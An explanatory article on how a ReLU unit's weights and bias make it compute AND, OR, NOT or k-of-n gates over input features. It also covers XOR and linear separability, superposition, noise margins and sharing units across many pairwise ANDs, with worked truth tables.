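# How a ReLU unit with a bias computes AND and OR over its input features

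## Units, features and logical gates

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many artificial neurons, or units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a unit can detect a combination of properties. Depending on the bias, its output is positive either only when all of the chosen properties are present in the input (logical AND) or when at least one of them is (logical OR).

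### The arithmetic of one unit

Call the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the bias b. The pre-activation is the total before the activation function acts on it:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. An input raises z if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. When the bias is negative, the unit outputs zero until the weighted sum exceeds the size of the bias.

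A ReLU unit with two inputs, each 1 if a property is present and 0 if it is absent, can compute AND or OR with the same weights, depending on its bias. For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.6 and the bias is −1, the pre-activation is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 when both properties are present, −0.2 with only the first, −0.4 with only the second, and −1 with neither. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the output is positive only when both properties are present, which is AND. If the bias is −0.5 instead, the four pre-activations are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, so the output is positive when at least one property is present, which is OR.

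Units come in layers. All the units in a layer receive the same inputs, but each has its own weights and bias. The list of their outputs, called the layer's activation vector, is the input to the next layer.

### Truth tables, and what it takes to compute a gate

A logical gate takes inputs that are true (1) or false (0) and returns 1 or 0. Its truth table lists the answer for every combination of inputs:

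| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | NOT x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OR is inclusive, so it is also true when both inputs are true. In everyday English, "or" often means exclusive or (XOR). Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) remark in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* that people ordinarily understand an offer of coffee or tea as an offer of one of the two. A single ReLU unit can compute AND, OR or NOT, but XOR takes more than one unit.

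A ReLU unit returns a number, though, and a truth table holds only 0 and 1. "This unit computes AND" can therefore mean two different things. The weaker claim is that the unit has the right rows: its output is positive on exactly those rows where the table has a 1, and zero on the others. The stronger claim is that it has the right values, exactly 1 and exactly 0. Four units show the difference:

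| x₁, x₂ | ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 1) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.5) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Gate | AND, right rows | AND, right values | OR, right rows | OR, right rows |

A single ReLU unit cannot output the correct values for OR, because the second feature always adds its weight to the first feature's contribution.

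The difference matters when another unit takes the output as its input. Suppose u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) represents "x₁ or x₂", and a second unit, ReLU(u + x₃ − 1), is meant to compute "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃". If x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, then u is 2 and the second unit outputs 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, which wrongly indicates that x₃ is present. The combination fails even though each unit on its own is a correct gate by one of the two standards. Changing the second unit to ReLU(u + 2x₃ − 2) fixes the error, but choosing that weight and bias requires knowing how large u can get.

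Ghoukasian and Kratsios compile a logical circuit into small ReLU subnetworks that reproduce each gate exactly when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked instead at small networks after ordinary training on logical formulas. They found what they call soft Boolean logic, in which the inputs are real numbers and AND takes the form ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), where b is a learned number that makes the output zero or positive in the right cases. Ordinary training doesn't force a unit to output exactly 1, so a claim that a trained network contains a gate is usually a claim about which rows of the truth table give a positive output.

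### The threshold units of 1943

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) introduced the idea of treating neurons as logic in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. In their model, a nerve cell either fires or stays silent at each time step. It fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active and none of its inhibitory synapses is. They drew small nets for "A or B", "A and B" and "A and not B", and proved that such nets can be joined to realise any expression made of these operations and time delays. One of their examples models an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for only a moment. In their net, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. They also noted that many different nets realise the same expression, so a formula does not determine how the cells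 are wired.

McCulloch and Pitts's nets could not compute plain NOT, because a net does not fire when none of its inputs fire. They proved that a net can compute an expression only if the expression is false when all of its components are false. A ReLU unit can compute NOT because a positive bias gives it an output even when its input is zero. ReLU(1 − x) is 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1.

In today's notation, a McCulloch–Pitts cell applies a step function to its pre-activation z, giving 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The bias acts as a negative threshold. Because the step function discards the size of the excess over the threshold, a cell that is active on the right rows of the truth table also has the right output values. ReLU keeps the excess, so in the first worked example it gives 0.4 where the step function would give 1. This makes the logic less clean, but it makes training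 possible. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights according to how a small change in them would change the output. The step function is flat on both sides of the threshold, so small changes in the weights generally have no effect on its output, whereas the output of an active ReLU unit changes with its weights.

### Features and directions

In the examples so far, each input was a property marked 0 or 1. Only the first layer of a network can be guaranteed inputs like these. A unit in a deeper layer takes the outputs of other units as its inputs, so calling it an AND of two properties requires first identifying where the previous layer represents them.

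A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three ways to make this definition precise. They lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, though they concede that this is slightly circular. They find "any function of the input" too broad, since it would count a blend of cat and car as a feature alongside cat and car. They find "any property that people can understand" too narrow, since a network that predicts protein structure might represent a chemical regularity that nobody has yet described.

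Sometimes one unit carries one feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. In other cases the feature lies along a direction, which is a mixture of units in fixed proportions. If feature k has the value fₖ and the direction φₖ, the activation vector is the sum f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …. A feature on a single unit is the special case in which φₖ has one nonzero entry.

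Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures behind this. The activation function acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with the units' axes. But when there are more features to represent than units, they can't all line up. In parts of a network with no activation function on their coordinates, such as the residual stream (the running sum that carries information between the layers of a language model), there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

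### More features than units

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. A layer of two units represents three features. It has no activation function, so the units' values can be negative. The features are arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The two coordinates are the values of the two units.

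*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, here three features in two dimensions. The arrows cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap.

A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated features. In the example, the first unit's value changes with all three features and the second unit's with two. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the axes, make both units polysemantic even though the features do not overlap.

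A *readout* is a weighted sum over the units that recovers the value of one feature. The weights are the coordinates of that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, its readout correctly gives 1.

*Interference* is the error that other features cause in a readout. When only the first feature is present, the readouts for the second and third are −0.5 each instead of 0. Applying a ReLU to each readout removes these negative errors and makes recovery exact. Other arrangements produce small positive errors. Elhage and colleagues explain that a negative bias helps with these, because it subtracts a little from every readout and the ReLU then sets any negative result to 0.

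The arrangement depends on *sparsity*, which means that only a few of the possible features are present on any one input. If two of the three features are present together, each of their readouts gives 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the layer looks the same as it does on an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart. When each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of inputs when each is present 50% of the time.

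Arrangements like this can emerge from training without being designed, at least in small models. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

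*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two senses in which a layer can represent a feature that is either present or absent. The weak sense requires only that some weighted sum be larger on every input with the feature than on every input without it. The strong sense requires the sum to be within a small error ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. The paper proves that if two features are represented only in the weak sense, even a further ReLU layer may fail to make their AND separable, because the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small. If they are represented in the strong sense, two units that read them off are enough to make both their AND and their OR available to the next layer.

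### Reading a network as a circuit diagram

If units are gates over features, someone could read a trained network roughly as an engineer reads a circuit diagram, and work out what it does on untried inputs. At present, most of what people know about a large network comes from watching its behaviour on examples. Olah and colleagues argued that people can read meaningful algorithms off the weights of InceptionV1, and reported circuits in it that implement AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features. Adler and colleagues want to recover such circuits from the weights and biases alone. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) describes a method that replaces every block of a trained attention network with fixed logic, so that people can read predicates and rules instead of weights. Superposition is the main obstacle to reading networks in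 these ways. Olah and colleagues observe that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Some of those connections may be only by-products of the overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such interference weights as a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to describing the whole circuit.

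## Choosing weights and a bias to make one unit an AND or an OR

Anyone who wants to build a gate, or to recognise one among a trained network's weights, has to know which weights and biases produce it. With inputs of 0 and 1 the answer comes from four inequalities, because a unit with two inputs has only four possible pre-activations. Each must be positive where the truth table has a 1, and zero or negative elsewhere:

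| x₁, x₂ | Pre-activation | AND requires | OR requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | b | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 |
| 0, 1 | w₂ + b | ≤ 0 | > 0 |
| 1, 0 | w₁ + b | ≤ 0 | > 0 |
| 1, 1 | w₁ + w₂ + b | > 0 | > 0 |

### Which biases give AND and which give OR

In each column one requirement follows from the other three. For AND, w₁ + b is at most 0, but adding w₂ makes it positive, so w₂ must be positive. By the same reasoning w₁ is positive. Since b is at most −w₁, it is negative, and the first row takes care of itself. The conditions for AND are therefore:

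w₁ + b ≤ 0, w₂ + b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b > 0

The unit computes OR if b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. These conditions make both weights positive, so the last row is positive too.

With both weights equal to 1, the unit computes AND when −2 < b ≤ −1 and OR when −1 < b ≤ 0. Unequal weights leave a gap between the two ranges. The weights 0.8 and 0.6 from the earlier example give AND when −1.4 < b ≤ −0.8 and OR when −0.6 < b ≤ 0. When −0.8 < b ≤ −0.6, the first feature alone makes the output positive but the second alone does not, so the unit detects only the first feature. Each range is as wide as the smaller weight, and the gap is as wide as the difference between the weights. A bias above 0 makes the output positive on every row, and a bias of −1.4 or less makes it zero on every row.

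These conditions only determine which rows are positive. To match AND's values exactly, the unit must also output 1 when both features are present, so w₁ + w₂ + b = 1. With the other two conditions, this means both weights must be at least 1. The simplest solution is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) is also exact. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use weights of 1 with a bias of −1 for AND and 0 for OR, and note that infinitely many other choices would work.

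With n inputs and weights of 1, the weighted sum counts the features present. If one is missing, the sum is at most n − 1, so the AND of n features is ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)). *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) uses such units to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Bates derives every weight from the machine's rules, without training. What the machine does next depends on its current state and the symbol it is reading, so each state-symbol pair gets its own two-input AND unit with a bias of −1. A machine that checks whether parentheses balance has six states and five symbols, so it needs 30 of these units, exactly one of which is positive at each step.

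### From OR to AND by moving only the bias

Between OR and AND lie the k-of-n units, which are positive when at least k of their n features are present. With weights of 1, a unit is positive when the number of features present exceeds −b, so a k-of-n unit needs a bias above −k and up to −(k − 1). A three-input unit passes through all the cases as its bias falls:

| Bias | 0 present | 1 present | 2 present | 3 present | Gate |
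|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | OR (1-of-3) |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2-of-3 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND (3-of-3) |

*Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto, 2026) proves the corresponding result for units whose inputs and outputs are −1 and +1. With all the weights equal, the bias alone can select any k, from OR through majority to AND. The paper applies this to rank filters, which replace each pixel of an image with, for example, the median or the second-smallest value in its neighbourhood. Suppose the five values in a neighbourhood are 6, 3, 7, 5 and 5. For each brightness level, a 4-of-5 unit receives five inputs that record which values reach that level. At least four values reach each of the levels 1 to 5, but only two reach level 6. The unit is therefore positive at five levels, and this count equals the second-smallest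 value, 5.

Unequal weights produce other formulas. With weights 2, 1 and 1, a unit passes through four different formulas as its bias falls from 0 to −3:

| Bias | The unit is positive when |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least one feature is present |
| −1 | x₁ is present, or both x₂ and x₃ are |
| −2 | x₁ is present together with x₂ or x₃ |
| −3 | all three features are present |

No bias turns these weights into a 2-of-3 unit. The unit would have to be positive when only x₂ and x₃ are on and zero when only x₁ is on, but the weighted inputs add up to 2 in both cases. In general, positive weights can form a k-of-n unit only if the k smallest add up to more than the k − 1 largest.

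*pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) codes false as −1 and true as 1, and sets the bias to δ(max|w| − Σ|w|), where max|w| is the size of the largest weight and Σ|w| is the sum of all the sizes. Setting δ to 1 is meant to give AND, and setting it to −1 is meant to give OR. Marcondes and colleagues note that the gate is exact when every weight is more than half the size of the largest. Weights of 1 and 0.4 fail this condition. With δ = 1, their bias is −0.4, so if the first input is true and the second is false, the pre-activation is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive even though AND should be false. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) defines a "soft-valued truth table" that would expose this error by listing the unit's output for every combination of −1 and 1 inputs.

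### Why one unit overshoots on OR

In the table above, the AND unit outputs exactly 1 and the OR unit outputs 1, 2 or 3. No choice of weights avoids this. Suppose a two-input unit outputs 0 when neither feature is present and exactly 1 when either one is present alone. Then b ≤ 0, w₁ + b = 1 and w₂ + b = 1. Adding the two equations gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b = 2. With both features present, the pre-activation is therefore

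w₁ + w₂ + b = 2 − b ≥ 2

and the output is at least 2 instead of 1. The same argument for n inputs shows that the output is at least as large as the number of features present.

With a bias of 0 and inputs of 0 or more, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, so the unit computes a plain sum rather than a logical OR. Its interaction contrast (the effect of the two inputs together beyond the sum of their separate effects) is therefore zero.

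An exact OR is still cheap. The unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 when both features are absent and 0 otherwise, a gate known as NOR. Subtracting its output from 1 gives OR:

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) = 0, 1, 1, 1

on the four rows in order. The subtraction needs no unit of its own, because the next layer can absorb it into its weights and bias. This repairs the faulty circuit for "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" from the discussion of truth tables. If v is the output of the NOR unit, the second unit becomes ReLU((1 − v) + x₃ − 1), which simplifies to ReLU(x₃ − v). It gives the right answer on all eight rows, and nobody has to work out how large an intermediate value can become. Bates puts the subtraction inside a second ReLU unit, so that OR has a unit of its own in the following layer.

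Ghoukasian and Kratsios use two units in the same layer instead. If s is the sum of the inputs, their OR is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where the second unit removes everything above 1. For inputs of 0 or more, both repairs compute the smaller of s and 1. Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, defines OR the same way.

The overshoot also disappears if no two features can occur together, since the sum then never exceeds 1. Bates relies on this in the Turing machine, where only one of the 30 AND units is positive at a time, so the next layer can combine them by addition.

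### Negative weights: NOT and "x₁ but not x₂"

A feature with a negative weight lowers the pre-activation. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a bias of 0 and outputs 1 when x₁ is present without x₂. If both are present, they cancel and the output is 0. If only x₂ is present, the pre-activation is −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

Replacing x with 1 − x in a gate negates that input. The term wx becomes w − wx, so the weight changes sign and the bias rises by w. In an AND, each required feature therefore has a weight of 1, each forbidden feature has a weight of −1, and the bias is 1 minus the number of required features. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂ but not x₃". If every feature is forbidden, the bias is +1, which gives NOT for one input and NOR for two.

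| Condition | Unit | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ but not x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| neither (NOR) | ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ or x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ or not x₂ | ReLU(1 + x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| not both (NAND) | ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The units with one positive row output exactly the right values. The units with three positive rows compute ORs of features or their negations, and each outputs too large a value on one row.

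To guarantee an output of 0 whenever its feature is present, a negative weight must be at least as large in magnitude as the highest pre-activation the other inputs can produce. A smaller weight can be outweighed by positive input, unlike an inhibitory synapse in McCulloch and Pitts's model. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), intended as "x₁ or x₂, but not x₃", still outputs 1 when all three features are present. The highest pre-activation from x₁ and x₂ is 2, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃) works.

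### XOR and linear separability

Exclusive or has to be positive when exactly one feature is present:

b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights and bias make one unit compute XOR. The proof uses only the sign of the pre-activation, so replacing ReLU with a step function would not help.

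Jurafsky and Martin explain the result geometrically. The four inputs are the corners of a square, and the equation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0 describes a straight line. The unit's output is positive on one side of the line and zero on the other. Changing only the bias slides the line without turning it. For AND, the line separates (1, 1) from the other corners, and for OR it separates (0, 0) from the others. The positive cases of XOR lie at opposite corners, as do its negative cases, and no straight line separates one pair from the other. A Boolean function whose positive and negative cases can be separated by a straight line is *linearly separable*. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The quantity w₁ + w₂ + 2b in the proof is twice the pre-activation at the centre of the square, which is the midpoint of both pairs of corners. To compute XOR, this quantity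 would have to be positive because the output is positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but also zero or negative because the output is zero at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Jurafsky and Martin credit Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) with the proof that a single unit cannot compute some very simple functions. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a trainable unit with a step output, in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert also studied machines whose first layer is a set of detectors that each inspect part of the input. They proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of active inputs is odd, which is XOR extended to many inputs, only if at least one detector is connected to all the inputs. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that networks can combine their basic operations into larger expressions, but some critics thought the book implied that networks of many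 units had the same limits as single units.

Two units and a readout are enough for XOR:

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Jurafsky and Martin, who take this solution from a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, stress that the hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, (1, 0). A line can separate that point from the other two hidden-layer points, (0, 0) and (2, 1).

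The readout computes "OR but not AND". The AND unit needs a weight of −2 because the OR unit outputs 2 when both features are present. Changing that weight to −1 gives an exact OR, and changing it to 0 gives the plain sum. The two units have the same weights and biases in all three cases, so the network's function depends on the next layer as well as on the gates. Ghoukasian and Kratsios extend the pattern to any number of inputs. For three inputs with sum s, they use ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2), which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s rises from 0 to 3.

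Bates instead computes XOR as the AND of "not both" and "at least one". This takes three layers, but every intermediate value is exactly 0 or 1, so the gates can be connected without adjusting their weights. XOR can also be computed with two units, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Each unit detects one feature without the other, and the two are never both positive, so their sum never exceeds 1.

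### How many functions one unit can compute

There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, since the output in each of the four rows of the truth table can be 0 or 1. One unit can compute all of them except XOR and its negation. The other 14 are threshold functions, which means each can be computed by comparing one weighted sum with one threshold. They are the six conditions in the table of negative weights, the two obtained by exchanging x₁ and x₂, the four functions that depend on a single input, and the two constants.

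The proportion drops quickly as inputs are added. The counts below come from OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences:

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Threshold functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

A single unit also cannot compute some formulas that involve no negation, such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". The unit would need w₁ + w₂ + b and w₃ + w₄ + b to be positive, and w₁ + w₃ + b and w₂ + w₄ + b to be at most 0. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 2b, so this total would have to be both positive and at most 0. XOR led to the same kind of contradiction.

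Not every threshold function is an AND, an OR or another k-of-n gate. Of the 104 threshold functions for three inputs, 72 depend on all three. If negated features count as features, 8 of these are ANDs, 8 are ORs and 8 are 2-of-3 gates. The other 48 are mixed formulas, either "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" or "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)", with any of the three features in the place of x₁. Three large weights and a negative bias are therefore not enough to identify an AND. Confirming that a unit computes an AND requires checking all eight input combinations.

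### Inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1

Inside a trained network, a feature can be weakly or strongly present, and ReLU puts no upper limit on its value. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) can therefore make two kinds of error. With inputs (1.5, 0), it outputs 0.5 although the second feature is absent. With inputs (0.4, 0.4), the pre-activation is −0.2, so the output is 0 although both features are weakly present. The unit is active when the sum of its inputs exceeds 1, which matches AND only if neither feature can exceed 1 on its own.

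A bias of −1.5 would prevent the false positive at (1.5, 0), but the unit would then also output zero at (0.7, 0.7). Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem either. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). If the pre-activation is zero or negative at all three corners, it is zero or negative everywhere inside the triangle. A unit that outputs zero when both features are absent and when either one appears alone at strength 1.5 must therefore also output zero for the weak pair. Detecting weak pairs without responding to strong single features requires an earlier layer that brings the features to a common scale.

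An OR unit has similar trouble with partial evidence. With weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5, it outputs zero when one input is 0.4 and the rest are zero, but 0.3 when two inputs are 0.4. That is an error unless weak evidence for two different features should count as clear evidence for one.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios assign logical meaning to their network's output only when the inputs are 0 or 1. Their AND includes a second unit that caps the output at 1, which limits the size of an error but doesn't prevent one. For the inputs (1.5, 0), the AND still outputs 0.5.

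### Margin and noise

For an AND over n features, the total is n when all are present and n − 1 when one is missing, so the threshold has to fit into a gap that is only 1/n of the full total. With ten features, a bias of −9.5 puts the threshold in the middle of the gap. If every feature has a strength of 0.94, the total is only 9.4 and the unit stays off even when all ten are present. If every feature has a strength of 1.06, nine of them add up to 9.54 and turn it on. An OR unit with a bias of −0.5 handles this variation easily, because a single feature turns it on at anything above half its normal strength. However, small errors from absent features are more likely to turn on an OR unit by mistake. If 100 absent features each contribute 0.01, their total of 1 is twice the threshold.

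Suppose that every input lies within ε of its correct value, 0 or 1. When exactly k of n features are present, the total can be as low as k − nε, and when k − 1 are present it can be as high as k − 1 + nε. A threshold halfway between k − 1 and k separates the two cases only if nε is less than a half:

ε < 1/(2n)

The limit is the same for OR, AND and everything between them. It is 0.25 for two inputs, 0.05 for ten and 0.005 for a hundred. Marcondes and colleagues find an equivalent bound when they replace hard inputs of −1 and +1 with a smooth curve of steepness α. They prove that the filter remains exact if α exceeds ln(2n − 1), and at that steepness each input is within 1/(2n) of its correct value on a scale from 0 to 1. This precision conflicts with training. In their denoising experiment, exactness would have required α above about 1,445, but they used α = 10 to compute the gradients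 because a gentler curve spreads the adjustment over all the inputs. They computed the filter's output with the exact operation.

Random errors partly cancel, so they do less damage than the worst case. If each input has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the total has a standard deviation of σ√n. With the threshold in the middle of the gap, the error rate for σ = 0.1 is as follows:

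| Features in the AND | Standard deviation of the total | Error rate when all, or all but one, are present |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 31% |

To keep this rate below 1%, an AND can have at most 4 inputs at σ = 0.1, or 18 at σ = 0.05. Multiplying the weights and bias by the same number does not help, because it enlarges the noise along with the gap.

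The standard AND formula, with a bias of −(n − 1), is a poor choice under noise. When one feature is missing, the pre-activation is exactly 0, so symmetric noise makes the output positive half the time. These false outputs are small because ReLU outputs only the amount above 0, but a later unit with a large weight could amplify them. The unit ReLU(2(x₁ + … + xₙ) − (2n − 1)) still outputs exactly 1 when all features are present, and its threshold is midway between n − 1 and n active features. However, it doubles any noise in a correct positive output.

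The middle of the gap is the best position only if the two errors are equally common and equally harmful. Sparse features violate the first condition. If two features are each present on 5% of inputs, independently of each other, exactly one is present on 9.5% of inputs and both on only 0.25%. With weights of 1, σ = 0.2 and a bias of −1.5, a lone feature triggers the unit about 4% of the time. Because lone features are 38 times as common as pairs, about 60% of the unit's positive outputs are false.

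For an AND with weights of 1, the bias that minimises the total number of errors is approximately

b = −(n − ½) − nσ² ln r

where r is the number of inputs with exactly one feature missing for each input with all of them present. In this example the result is −1.79. The share of false outputs falls to about 11%, and the unit now misses 23% of the genuine pairs instead of 4%. If missing a pair is worse than raising a false alarm, the bias should be closer to zero.

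## Computing many ANDs with fewer units than gates

With m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A layer that uses one unit for the AND of each pair needs 499,500 units for 1,000 features and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million. When few features are present, most of these units output zero. If five of the 1,000 features are present, for example, so are ten pairs, and the other 499,490 units output zero. Pairs that rarely occur together can share units, though this causes some interference.

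### Sharing units between pairs

Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that computes all the pairwise ANDs at once:

1. Connect each unit to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each feature in the subset.
2. Set every bias to −1. Each unit is then a 2-of-n unit, and its output is the number of its features that are present, minus 1.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the units connected to both.

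The average is a readout, so the next layer can absorb it into its weights.

Take three units connected to the features {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}. All three contain features 1 and 2, so their average is the readout for "1 AND 2":

| Features present | Unit {1, 2, 3} | Unit {1, 2, 4} | Unit {1, 2, 5} | Readout | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
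| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are present, the first unit activates for the wrong pair. The other two units are zero, so averaging shrinks the error to 1/3, and a threshold of 1/2 removes it. Feature 3 also adds 1/3 when the right pair is present. In the last row, a different wrong pair activates each unit, and the readout is the same as for features 1 and 2 alone, so no threshold can separate those two inputs. The construction therefore depends on sparsity, which makes such inputs rare.

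More units dilute the interference. Suppose that a layer has 10,000 units for 1,000 features, and that each unit connects to each feature with a probability of 5%. A unit then has about 50 features and serves about 1,250 pairs, and each pair shares about 25 units. The average readout for a pair depends on how many features are present in total:

| Members of the pair present | Average readout, 3 features present | Average readout, 30 features present |
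|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.007 | 0.71 |
| One | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| Both | 1.05 | 2.40 |

The layer has about one-fiftieth as many units as there are pairs. A threshold of 1/2 easily separates the averages when three features are present, but all three averages exceed it when 30 are present.

Like a single AND unit, the layer also gives false positives if a feature can exceed 1.

The same method extends to ANDs of n features, with a bias of −(n − 1) and denser connections. It also computes OR, because x₁ OR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ AND x₂). Hänni and colleagues use the fact that any small Boolean formula can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs.

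### How wide the layer has to be

The averages in the example allow for occasional unlucky overlaps, but a guarantee has to cover every pair and every input with at most s features present. Hänni and colleagues require each readout to be within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on all such inputs.

In a layer of d units, the construction connects each unit to each feature with probability p = log² m/√d. Each pair of features then shares about p²d = log⁴ m units, so it is very unlikely that any pair shares none. A third feature connects to only a fraction p of the pair's units, so its interference shrinks as d grows. For fixed s, the total error is at most of order log⁴ m/√d. A width of order log⁸ m/ε², which grows more slowly than any power of m, therefore keeps the error below ε.

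That result, the paper's Theorem 1, assumes that each feature arrives on its own input coordinate. Theorem 2 covers features that are already in superposition. The layer then has to read the features from overlapping directions, which adds error. It does this by combining the readouts with its own input weights. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a lower limit on the interference for any choice of directions and linear readouts. If F features share d dimensions and each readout responds to its own feature with strength 1, the mean squared interference between features is at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square interference is therefore at least 0.03. Random directions come very close to this limit.

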